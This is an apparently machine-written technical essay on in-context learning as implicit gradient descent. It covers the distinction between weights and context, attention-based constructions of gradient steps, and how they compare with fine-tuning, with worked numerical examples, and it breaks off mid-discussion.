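# In-context learning as implicit gradient descent, and the line between weights and context

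## Weights, context and the two ways a language model can learn

In-context learning happens when a language model gets better at a task because of material in its prompt, such as a few worked examples, while the model itself stays the same. Fine-tuning, the more familiar way to teach a model something new, trains it further on new data and changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. For example, a company that wants to sort complaints by department can give the model ten sorted complaints followed by a new one and ask for the missing label. Or it can train the model on a few thousand sorted complaints and then send each new one alone.

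Changing a model's weights and giving it a prompt can produce the same result, but from outside they have little else in common. Several mathematical results indicate that a network can run something like a training procedure internally while it processes a prompt, and that a suitable change to its weights could reproduce the prompt's effect. To judge whether the two are the same kind of learning, we need a fairly exact picture of what stays fixed and what changes when a language model runs.

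### One function, three arguments

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the model calculates a probability for each token that could come next. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, start from an informal definition along these lines: a language model is a collection of probability distributions, one for every possible string, over the symbol that follows it. Nobody could write such a collection out. A trained network is a compact way of calculating any entry on demand, and one can write it as a single function:

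F(weights, context, query) = probabilities for the next token

The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model runs. The *context* is the sequence of tokens that the model has received or produced so far, on which its next output depends. The *query* is the last part of the context, which the model has to answer, but treating it as a separate input to the function makes it easier to study what the rest of the context contributes. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses the same function without the separate input and limits the context to K tokens, where K is the size of the model's context window.

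Evaluating F once is called a *forward pass* and gives probabilities for only the next token. To produce a sentence, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs F again on the longer sequence.

### A forward pass on ten tokens

Take this prompt:

1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →

Suppose each number, arrow and comma is one token, for a total of ten tokens. The pattern is tripling, so a good model gives "12" a high probability. Cotterell and colleagues describe the steps a transformer takes, the transformer being the network design behind most current language models.

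The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Then the positions exchange information through *attention*. Each position multiplies its vector by three matrices of weights and so obtains three new vectors, its query, its key and its value. (This query is a vector inside the network, and shares only a name with the query slot in F.) At the last arrow, the network takes the dot product of that position's query q with the key k of every position up to and including its own, and divides by the square root of the vector length D. A function called the softmax turns the ten scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The output of attention is the values, mixed in those shares:

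$$a = s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + \dots + s_{10} v_{10}, \qquad (s_1, \dots, s_{10}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q \cdot k_1}{\sqrt{D}}, \dots, \frac{q \cdot k_{10}}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

The network adds *a* to the vector that was already at the last arrow. It then sends the sum through a *feed-forward layer*, a small neural network that works on each position separately, and adds the result to that sum. All this makes up one transformer layer. A model stacks many such layers, each with its own weights, and turns the final vector at the last arrow into probabilities for the next token.

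Stacking layers allows later layers to use information that earlier layers have combined. When the vector at "6" enters the first layer, it represents only that a 6 is in seventh place. Attention can add that a 2 appeared two places earlier. In the second layer, attention at the last arrow can then use a vector that already represents the pair (2, 6). The architecture allows this, but whether a particular trained model does it on this prompt is an empirical question.

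All the intermediate numbers in a pass, from the first vectors to the final sums, are *activations*. They depend on both the weights and the context. A share multiplies a value vector just as a weight would, but its size depends partly on the context. The claim that attention can carry out a step of gradient descent builds on this kind of arithmetic.

Once the model has produced "12", the next forward pass has eleven tokens to process, and ten of them are old. Each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, so the keys and values at the first ten positions are the same as before. Software therefore stores them in a *key-value cache*. The cache saves a lot of computation, but it adds no information as long as all the original tokens are still available, because anyone with the weights and the tokens can recalculate it. Cotterell and colleagues stress the contrast with older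 recurrent networks, which build each internal state from the previous one, whereas a transformer computes its encoding of each symbol from the symbols themselves.

### Learning the same task twice

Zekri and colleagues describe in-context learning as a model adapting its predictions at run time, using examples or prompts, without any update to its parameters. In the tripling prompt, the model learns the rule from the two finished pairs. Without them, it might well answer the query "4 →" with 5. The effect can also be measured on material that no model could have memorised. Zekri and colleagues prompted language models from 2023 and 2024 with sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next item depends only on the present one. The models' errors scaled with prompt length as the researchers' theory predicted, and the models learned the chains better than a statistical estimator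 that is optimal for the worst case.

Fine-tuning on the same task would use a file of lines such as "1 → 3" and "7 → 21", and a procedure called gradient descent. It starts from a loss L(w), a number that measures how badly the network with weights w predicts the data. Gradient descent works out the slope of the loss with respect to each weight (the list of all these slopes is the gradient, ∇L) and moves every weight a small step against its slope, again and again:

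$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w), \qquad \text{where } \eta \text{ is the step size}$$

A tiny model with one weight, w, predicts y as wx. Its loss on the (x, y) pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) is ½Σ(wx − y)². Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 1.5 on the first step and 2.25 on the second, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

After fine-tuning, the model answers "4 →" on its own with 12 in every conversation that uses the new weights. The old weights are gone unless somebody kept a copy. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the training may also change its behaviour where nobody intended, for instance in a recipe that contains "4 →".

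In-context learning has none of these effects. It happens during the forward pass, affects only one conversation, and leaves the weights unchanged. If the user deletes the two examples halfway through, they no longer affect the model's output, except through text it has already produced. When the conversation ends, nothing from it remains in the model. A saved transcript can restore the effect only if it is put back into the context.

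### A rule that stays and a state that changes

Computer science has long had terms for this contrast, and philosophers of mind borrowed them decades ago. Block (2007) explains in *What Is Functionalism?* that two functions specify a machine. One maps the present state and input to an output, and the other maps them to the next state. Together they form the *transition function*, or machine table, which stays fixed. The *state* is whatever about the machine can change as it runs and affects what it does next.

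A handout from MIT's *24.09 Minds and Machines*, a philosophy course, uses a vending machine that sells Coke for two quarters. Its state has two components, the number of drinks left and the number of quarters received since the last sale. Loaded with three cans, it has this table:

| Drinks left | Quarters received | Response to a quarter | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | lights up "25¢" | 3 drinks, 1 quarter |
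| 3 | 1 | dispenses a Coke | 2 drinks, 0 quarters |
| 2 | 0 | lights up "25¢" | 2 drinks, 1 quarter |
| 2 | 1 | dispenses a Coke | 1 drink, 0 quarters |
| 1 | 0 | lights up "25¢" | 1 drink, 1 quarter |
| 1 | 1 | dispenses a Coke | shut down |

(The text of the handout leaves the machine at one quarter after a sale. That looks like a slip, since every can after the first would then be half price.)

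The same coin can turn on a light at one moment and release a drink at the next, without any change to the machine's table. But to raise the price to three quarters, someone has to open the machine and install a different table.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used such tables for a theory of mind in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), he held that a creature's mental states are the states in its machine table, which may give probabilities where the vending machine has certainties. Block adds that no functionalist would say a Coke machine has desires, since the claim concerns a vastly more complex table. Most functionalists no longer strictly identify mental states with table states, because a table state is the *total* state of a system at a moment. Someone who expects rain and also wants coffee is in one total state, and the expectation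 of rain is only part of that state.

### Why a language model is a finite machine

People usually apply this picture to a language model by treating the weights as the rule and the context as the state. Adding a token to the context changes the state, like putting a quarter in the slot, while fine-tuning changes the rule, like a visit from the technician.

With a bounded context, the mapping is exact in a formal sense. Viriyasuthee (2026) proves this in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, assuming that the software always takes the most probable next token, so that chance plays no part. The vocabulary is finite and the context holds at most C tokens, so there are finitely many possible contexts, and each can be a separate state of a machine. When the model generates a token, the machine moves from the state for (t₁, …, t_C) to the state for (t₂, …, t_C, t_C+1), dropping the oldest token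 and adding the new one at the end. A token from the user causes the same shift. The resulting finite-state machine tracks the model's context at every step.

Conversely, a model with a context window of only two tokens can imitate any finite-state machine if one token represents the machine's current state, the other its input, and the model's output its next state.

Real systems usually pick the next token with some randomness, so they correspond to a Markov chain over contexts, whose table holds the probability of each transition. Zekri and colleagues read off the complete table of a toy network with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three by prompting it with every possible string. It has 14 states (2 + 4 + 8). For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, they estimate about 10^9632 possible transitions, compared with about 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. Most of those contexts are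 gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates how many could occur in real language. With a vocabulary of T tokens, their number grows like T·b^(K−1), where b, the number of plausible continuations at each step, is far smaller than T. Even so, no training set could contain more than a small fraction of them, so the weights have to supply the rest of the table by generalising.

The finite-machine result is useful because it shows that, for a model without external storage, the weights and the current context together determine the probabilities of everything that comes next. A finite machine can still be powerful, since a laptop is one too. Viriyasuthee also proves that a model with a bounded context reaches the full power of a Turing machine, the standard idealisation of a general computer, once it can read and rewrite an unlimited external store. The state then includes the store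 as well as the context.

Activations change from moment to moment, as the context does, but the context counts as the state because a transformer carries only its tokens forward from one step to the next. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) make this argument in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*, and add that a token only partly records the activations behind it. They compare this to calculating the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, while recording only whether the last number exceeded 1000. That record isn't enough to work out the next number. Whatever the model will need later must therefore be recoverable from the tokens, either because the weights can extract it again or because the model wrote it down.

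Some finite-state machines have a final state that a transformer cannot name immediately after reading a long enough series of inputs, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that this limit disappears if the transformer can first generate a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the input. Each token acts as "a kind of recurrent state". Their proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture, and it shows what suitable weights could do but not whether training would find them. The result fits well with the usual mapping, in which a language model uses the text to keep track of things across steps. That mapping is less secure when a context seems to have the same effect as new weights.

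### Standing and occurrent belief

Philosophers draw a line within belief that looks a little like the one between weights and context. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief is *occurrent* when she is actively thinking it, as she does while watching a sparrow take a dust bath. The rest of the time it is a *standing*, or dispositional, belief, which she holds without thinking of it. Nearly all beliefs are standing ones at any given moment because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an adult can have only a few of their beliefs in mind at once. Those who take beliefs to be mental representations describe this as the difference between stored content and content active in working memory.

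Weights may not correspond to a person's stored beliefs, nor context to what a person currently has in mind. A context can hold a hundred pages that are irrelevant to the next token, and an activation can draw on information that appears nowhere in the context. The comparison also assumes that a language model has beliefs, which is open to dispute.

Three questions remain. Does a forward pass over a prompt with examples learn by gradient descent in ordinary language models, as well as in networks that researchers build to show that it can? If so, or if a change of weights can always have the same effect as a context, is there still a line between a system's fixed rule and its changing state? And in belief change, does a prompt only give a model new evidence to weigh by its existing standards, while fine-tuning changes the standards, or are these two descriptions of the same thing?

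## How attention can carry out a step of gradient descent

The first good evidence that a forward pass can contain a training procedure comes from small transformers trained only on numbers. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on prompts that were each based on a different linear function, which multiplies each number in the input by its own fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Each prompt gave some inputs with their outputs, then a new input whose output the transformer had to predict. After training, it could do this for linear functions that weren't in its training data, about as accurately as least squares, the textbook method of choosing the function with the smallest total squared error. The same approach worked for harder families of functions, including decision trees and small neural networks.

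The fixed weights of a transformer that can do this must contain some general method for getting from examples to predictions. Researchers can try to identify that method in networks this small, but what they find may not apply to a large language model trained on text.

### A small model inside the forward pass

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) tested the hypothesis that a transformer encodes a smaller model in its activations and trains it on the examples in the prompt. The parameters of this *inner model*, the inner weights, depend on the prompt, unlike the transformer's own weights. For a linear function of one number, the inner model is y = wx, with a single inner weight w.

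Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The rule is doubling, so the answer should be 6. The inner model starts at w = 0, and its loss measures the squared error on the N = 2 pairs:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad L'(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w-2) + 2(2w-4)\big] = 2.5w - 5$$

(The earlier tripling example did not divide by N, so its steps were twice as large.) At w = 0 the slope is −5. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 0.5, and the inner model predicts 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. At w = 0.5 the slope is −3.75, so a second step moves w to 0.875 and the prediction to 2.625. With a step size of 0.4, a single step from w = 0 would have moved w to 2 and given the correct answer, 6.

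But 0.4 is the right step size only for these two pairs. If the prompt contains (2, 4) and (4, 8) instead, the rule is still doubling, but the slope at w = 0 is −20. A step size of 0.4 then moves w to 8, and the prediction for 3 is 24. A method with a fixed step size will be too slow on some prompts and overshoot on others, which explains a good deal about what trained networks do.

When inputs and outputs are vectors, the inner weights form a matrix W, and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes it by

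$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W x_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

### Lowering the targets instead of changing the weights

A transformer has no obvious place to keep W, let alone a way of updating it during a forward pass. A construction by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gets around this. (It builds on earlier work on fast-weight networks, whose weights change as they run.) After one step, the inner model's error on example i is

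$$(W + \Delta W)x_i - y_i = W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$$

The error is the same whether we update the inner weights and keep the target y_i, as on the left, or keep the weights and update the target, as on the right. In the doubling example, moving w from 0 to 0.5 leaves errors of −1.5 and −3. Keeping w at 0 and lowering the targets from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3 gives the same errors. The targets are part of the data, which enter the network as activations, so attention can change them.

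The construction makes one simplification to attention. It drops the softmax, so that the output is a plain sum of values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query vector. This is *linear attention*. Each example is a single token, the vector (x_i, y_i), and the query is a token with an empty slot for the answer. The layer updates token e_j by

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_j)$$

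where P is one more matrix of weights, the projection, which acts on the sum before the layer adds it to the token. The sum covers only the example pairs and leaves out the query token. Von Oswald and colleagues choose these weights:

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and W₀ holds the starting values of the inner weights. The key and query matrices keep x and blank out y, so the dot product of a key and a query vector is simply x_i · x_j. The value matrix turns each example into W₀x_i − y_i, the inner model's error on that example before it has learned anything. The projection supplies the step size. Together they change the y slot of every token as follows:

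$$y_j \leftarrow y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0 x_i - y_i)(x_i \cdot x_j) = y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

This is the change of targets that a step of gradient descent requires. The query token goes through the same update. Its y slot starts at −W₀x, which is zero if the inner weights start at zero, and ends up holding the negative of the new prediction. A later layer can flip the sign.

With the numbers from the doubling example, the two values are −2 and −4, the dot products with the query are 1 × 3 and 2 × 3, and η/N is 0.05:

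$$0.05 \times \big[(-2)(3) + (-4)(6)\big] = 0.05 \times (-30) = -1.5$$

Flipping the sign gives 1.5, as before. A second layer with the same weights then treats the lowered targets as its data and takes another step:

| y slot of the token | Pair with x = 1 | Pair with x = 2 | Query, x = 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
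| After two layers | 1.125 | 2.25 | −2.625 | 2.625 |

The inner weight 0.5 doesn't appear in this calculation. It shows up only in how the output depends on the query. Given the same two pairs, the layer would output 5 for a query of 10 and 50 for a query of 100. The inner model therefore describes what the layer does with every possible query once the context is in place. The prompt determines w, while the step size and the starting point are in the transformer's weights, which the prompt can't change.

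A single layer like this can be described without mentioning learning. If the inner weights start at zero, the layer adds up the examples' targets, giving more influence to examples whose inputs line up with the query. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that this is an old statistical technique called kernel smoothing, but they consider that description natural only for a single layer. When several layers lower the same targets in turn, each working on the errors that the previous one left, the calculation looks much more like a procedure for reducing a loss. I think they are right, and that the phrase "gradient descent" is useful only from the second layer on.

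Akyürek and colleagues independently found a different construction. It uses complete transformer layers, including softmax and feed-forward parts, and keeps the inner weights as explicit numbers among the activations. Each layer performs one simple operation, such as copying a number from one token to another or multiplying two stored numbers. A chain of these layers calculates the inner model's prediction for one example, subtracts the target, computes the gradient, updates w and applies the updated w to the query. The number of layers needed for one step doesn't depend on how many inputs each example has. A second construction uses the same kind of layers for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large inner weights. It uses an example to update the solution directly, without following a gradient, but needs more space in the activations.

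Both constructions prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks to see what weights it would learn. Each task had ten examples, and each example paired ten input numbers between −1 and 1 with one output. A hidden set of ten random weights determined the task's outputs. Training reduced the squared error on the query, using new tasks at every step. For comparison, they also took the layer they had constructed by hand and searched for the step size that gave it the lowest error.

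On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer and the constructed one had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Their predictions also changed at almost the same rates as the query changed. Because both layers are linear in the query, these rates are the weights of their inner models, so the two layers had fitted nearly the same inner model to each set of examples.

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. Doubling the product of the key and query matrices and halving the product of the value and projection matrices leaves the output unchanged, so many sets of weights give identical results here. After correcting for this, they found a close match, visible by eye, between the trained weights and the constructed ones. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights also had the same loss, whereas averaging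 the weights of two networks that work differently would usually produce a bad network.

The researchers then tested both layers on data unlike the training data, making the inputs or the hidden weights larger or drawing the inputs from different distributions. On larger inputs, both layers got worse at the same rate. This is good evidence that the trained layer performs gradient descent, since a step size that suits inputs between −1 and 1 will overshoot on larger ones, just as 0.4 did on the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8). Applying the trained layer repeatedly made its predictions diverge, as did repeating the gradient descent step. When the researchers scaled every update to three quarters of its size, both methods steadily reduced the loss over 50 steps.

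For one linear attention layer on this task, the case is about as strong as it can be. When von Oswald and colleagues restored the features of an ordinary transformer that they had left out, the match became looser.

With the softmax restored, a single layer could no longer equal a step of gradient descent. The exponential function inside the softmax is roughly 1 + z for small z, and the 1 gives every example some influence even if its input is unrelated to the query. A layer with two attention heads (two sets of attention weights working side by side) can cancel most of this influence by subtracting one head's output from the other's. The trained two-headed layers had weights that did this and came much closer to gradient descent, though they still had difficulty matching its loss. Layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the activations at each token, also made the networks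 less accurate and less similar to gradient descent.

The construction also needs each input and its target in a single token. In text, a question and its answer arrive in separate tokens, so the network has to combine them first. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one attention layer can do this by copying each target into the token that holds its input. They then trained a two-layer network on inputs and targets in separate tokens. It reached the accuracy of one step of gradient descent, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before its error dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token, as expected if that layer had learned to copy. The training worked only with a softmax in the first layer. A language model cannot look ahead, so it would have to copy the input into the target's token instead. Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension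 of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, attributes the need for a special input format to linear attention always multiplying three matrices that come from the input, and shows that adding constants to each matrix makes the layer more flexible.

A feed-forward layer can extend this method to nonlinear functions. If the layer first turns each input x into a list of features m(x), attention can fit an inner model that is linear in the features but nonlinear in x. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of random amplitude and phase, with ten points from each wave as examples. They compared the trained transformer with a small neural network whose last layer received one actual step of gradient descent on the same ten points. The two produced similar curves both before and after the step.

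### Why one layer settles on one step

A single layer could compute many things other than a gradient step. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that, under certain conditions, none of them is better. The network must be one linear attention layer with a single head, followed by a linear readout, and each example must be one token. The inputs come from a standard normal distribution, which means that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. So do the hidden weights, which are new for every prompt, and the outputs contain some normally distributed noise. Any weights that minimise the expected squared error on the query x then make the layer predict

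$$\hat{y} = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

for some positive η. This is the prediction of an inner model that starts at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. (Here η absorbs the division by the number of examples.)

The proof also explains why. With no limits on the network, the best possible prediction would come from ridge regression, whose inner weights are

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

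where the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs and σ² is the variance of the noise. Mahankali and colleagues show that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's inner weights and these ideal ones. Training therefore pushes the layer towards ridge regression. But ridge regression requires the inverse of a matrix, and a single linear attention layer can only multiply and add. One gradient step is the closest it can get.

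So the layer performs gradient descent because of limits on what it can compute. Another of their results fits this reading. When they replaced the linear functions behind the training prompts with random neural networks, the best single layer still performed one step of gradient descent on a linear inner model. The outputs had more structure, but the layer could not use it.

The theorem identifies the best weights but does not show that training will reach them. Mahankali and colleagues report that Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett showed in 2023 that training does reach them under an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent on the transformer's weights.

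In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) independently proved a very similar theorem for outputs without noise. In their result, the best step size is n/(n + d + 1) for n examples with d inputs each, when the loss is an average over the examples. With ten examples of ten inputs, it is 10/21, or about 0.48, and it rises toward 1 as the number of examples grows.

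The best algorithm changes when some inputs vary more than others. Suppose the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 1/4. The loss then responds only weakly to the second inner weight, and plain gradient descent is slow to learn it. Ahn and colleagues show that the best single layer performs a step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix A before moving:

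$$w \leftarrow w - A\,\nabla L(w)$$

With many examples, A is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, so here it would multiply the second part of the gradient by about 4 and leave the first nearly unchanged. With few examples, the best A produces a smaller step. Mahankali and colleagues also found a preconditioned step in their version of the problem.

The matrix A is part of the transformer's weights and reflects the prompts used in training. If a new prompt has a second input that varies as much as the first, the layer will still multiply the second input's part of the gradient by 4 and will overshoot.

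### Deeper networks use better algorithms

By stacking the construction K times, one gets K steps of gradient descent. When von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with several linear attention layers, however, the networks did better than that. Their behaviour matched a variant that the researchers call GD++, in which each layer changes the inputs as well as the targets:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j)$$

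GD++ is meant to even out the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes in each direction. Plain gradient descent needs a step small enough for the direction with the most curvature, which makes it slow in the others. GD++ changes a curvature of λ to λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.05, curvatures of 10 and 1 become 2.5 and about 0.9. Their ratio falls from 10 to less than 3, so one step size can work reasonably well in both directions.

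A network that applied the same trained layer twice matched GD++ almost perfectly, and the researchers could again average its weights with those of a constructed network. For five layers with separate weights, they had to tune ten numbers, a step size and a γ for each layer, to get a similar match in behaviour. Averaging the weights no longer worked with the simple correction for scale. The five-layer match is weaker evidence than the single-layer match because it needed ten adjustable numbers instead of one.

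Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks on examples with five inputs, some of which varied much more than others. They restricted the weights so that each layer could perform only a preconditioned gradient step. The learned matrices were close to the inverse covariance, up to scale, and far from those of plain gradient descent. With a looser restriction, the networks learned a preconditioned form of GD++. The theorems for deeper networks are weaker than the one for a single layer, because they show that the training loss is flat, or very nearly flat, at weights of this kind, but not that these weights minimize it. The experiments suggest that they may, since the loss fell almost to zero.

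The details can depend on the network's design and even the length of the prompt. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied linear transformers that use the same weights in every layer. For two layers and two inputs, the best weights just rescale the gradient when the prompt has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotate it when there are 15 or more.

Akyürek and colleagues trained a complete 16-layer transformer, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, on linear functions of eight inputs and compared its predictions with those of several standard algorithms. Least squares matched the transformer by far the best, and a single step of gradient descent did much worse. With fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit the data perfectly, and the transformer's predictions agreed with the one that has the smallest weights, which least squares conventionally selects.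 When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the transformer behaved like ridge regression with the penalty that suited the amount of noise. This gives the same prediction as conditioning on the examples with a prior that matches the distribution of functions in training.

Single-layer transformers most resembled one step of gradient descent, though not very closely. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares.

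These comparisons show what the transformer's answers look like, which leaves open how it reaches them. Gradient descent also arrives at the least-squares solution if it runs for long enough, so a match with least squares can't rule it out. One difference between algorithms is how fast their errors shrink. *Second-order* methods use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the doubling example the curvature is 2.5, and the step size of 0.4 worked perfectly because 1/2.5 = 0.4. Newton's method calculates this factor afresh for each prompt. When there are many inputs, the factor is the inverse of a matrix, and a network can approximate it by repeated multiplication. For a single number the update is

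$$m \leftarrow 2m - 2.5\,m^2$$

which approaches 0.4. Starting from m = 0.1, with the inner weight equal to 5m, it gives the following predictions for the query 3, next to those of gradient descent with step size 0.1:

| Further updates | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 3.47 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 4.10 | 5.40 |
| 4 | 4.58 | 5.94 |

Gradient descent removes a quarter of the remaining error at each step. Newton's iteration squares the relative error, so four updates reduce the error as much as fifteen further steps of gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that deeper trained transformers use a similar second-order method rather than gradient descent, and that they can differ from single-layer models in this respect.

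Transformers can represent such methods. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, show that two linear attention layers are enough for one update of Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix. They also construct transformers that approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, which predicts the probabilities of categories. These are again constructions, so they don't show what transformers learn through training.

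The gradient descent and second-order accounts differ less than they seem to. GD++ already uses the curvature of the prompt's own examples, and von Oswald and colleagues note that its change to the inputs resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse matrix. On both accounts, successive layers improve a solution to the regression problem in the prompt. But strict gradient descent describes only the shallowest of these networks well.

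Researchers can also look for the inner model directly, whichever algorithm the transformer uses. Akyürek and colleagues did this with probes, small separate networks trained to read a given quantity from a transformer's activations. Their transformer had learned linear functions of four inputs. From around the seventh layer, the probes could recover the sum of the products of inputs and outputs, which both gradient descent and least squares need. From around the twelfth, they could recover the least-squares inner weights. Either algorithm would calculate the two quantities in this order. The probes had to be nonlinear to work well, so the transformer does not store these quantities as plainly as the constructions do. A probe can also find information that the transformer never uses, and Akyürek and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

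## Whether ordinary language models learn from context in this way

"Transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean three things. The first is that some choice of weights would make a transformer run gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, which the constructions of von Oswald, Akyürek and their colleagues prove. The second is that training on regression tasks leads to such weights, which holds for a single linear attention layer and, more loosely, for deeper networks. The third, which is how most people understand the sentence, is that models like GPT or LLaMA learn in context this way, but this doesn't follow from the first two because these models were trained on ordinary text, not regression tasks.

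Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that researchers have treated evidence about what transformers can do as evidence about what language models actually do. They state the claim about language models in its most general form, which is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any weights produced by training on text and any well-defined task. They admit that this may be too strong and that a version restricted to some tasks would be more reasonable, but nobody has specified the restrictions.

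The claim also doesn't specify which parameters gradient descent would change. In the regression experiments, it fits a small inner model with a simple gradient. Other researchers mean that a prompt acts like fine-tuning, as if gradient descent had changed the language model's own weights. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, point out that these are different hypotheses with the same name, and call the second the strong correspondence. A language model could fit a small inner model to its prompt without doing anything that resembles fine-tuning. Most of the evidence from real language models concerns the strong correspondence.

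### The dual form of attention

The best-known case for it is by Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They begin with an old observation about linear layers. Suppose a layer starts with weights W₀, and gradient descent trains it on inputs x₁, …, x_n. Each input contributes an error signal e_i, which is the slope of the loss at the layer's output multiplied by minus the step size. On a new input x, the trained layer gives

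$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0 x + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\,(x_i \cdot x), \qquad \Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i x_i^{\top}$$

The sum on the right is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues then run the argument backwards. They take an attention head in a GPT model, drop the softmax and the scaling factor, and separate the tokens of the examples from those of the query. The head's output becomes

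$$W_{\text{zero}}\,q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = (W_{\text{zero}} + \Delta W)\,q, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

where W_zero collects what the head would compute from the query's own tokens, with no examples in the prompt, and the sums run over the example tokens. Dai and colleagues call the values v_i "meta-gradients". On their account, a forward pass works out an update from the examples and applies it to the original model through attention.

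The algebra holds for any keys and values, including those of a network with random weights. In the earlier doubling example, the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the inputs 1 and 2 are the keys. A gradient step from w = 0 needs values proportional to the errors, 2 and 4. If the values were 7 and −1 instead, the head would still apply an "update" of 7 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 5, and would answer 15 for the query 3. This is even a gradient step on the loss −5w, but that loss falls without limit as w grows and has nothing to do with doubling. In von Oswald's construction, the values are the inner model's errors on the examples, so the term "gradient descent" is informative there. For a GPT model, someone would have to show that the values behave like errors, and the dual form doesn't show that.

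*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) presents a theorem for ordinary attention, in which the output of a softmax head equals the prediction of a reference model after one step of gradient descent, if the reference model is linear in a suitable list of features of the query. The paper treats this as confirming the equivalence. The theorem removes the objection that the dual form needs linear attention, but it does not establish what the values represent.

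### Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also looked for similarities in practice. They used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or which section a news story belongs to. In one condition, the model had up to 32 labelled examples in its prompt. In the other, they fine-tuned it on the same examples and then gave it each query alone. To make the fine-tuning as much like prompting as they could, they changed only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, in the order they appeared in the prompt.

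This fine-tuning improved accuracy much less than putting the examples in the prompt did. Averaged over the six tasks, the smaller model answered 55% of queries correctly with no examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in its prompt. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the figures were 70.5%, 73.9% and 92.7%.

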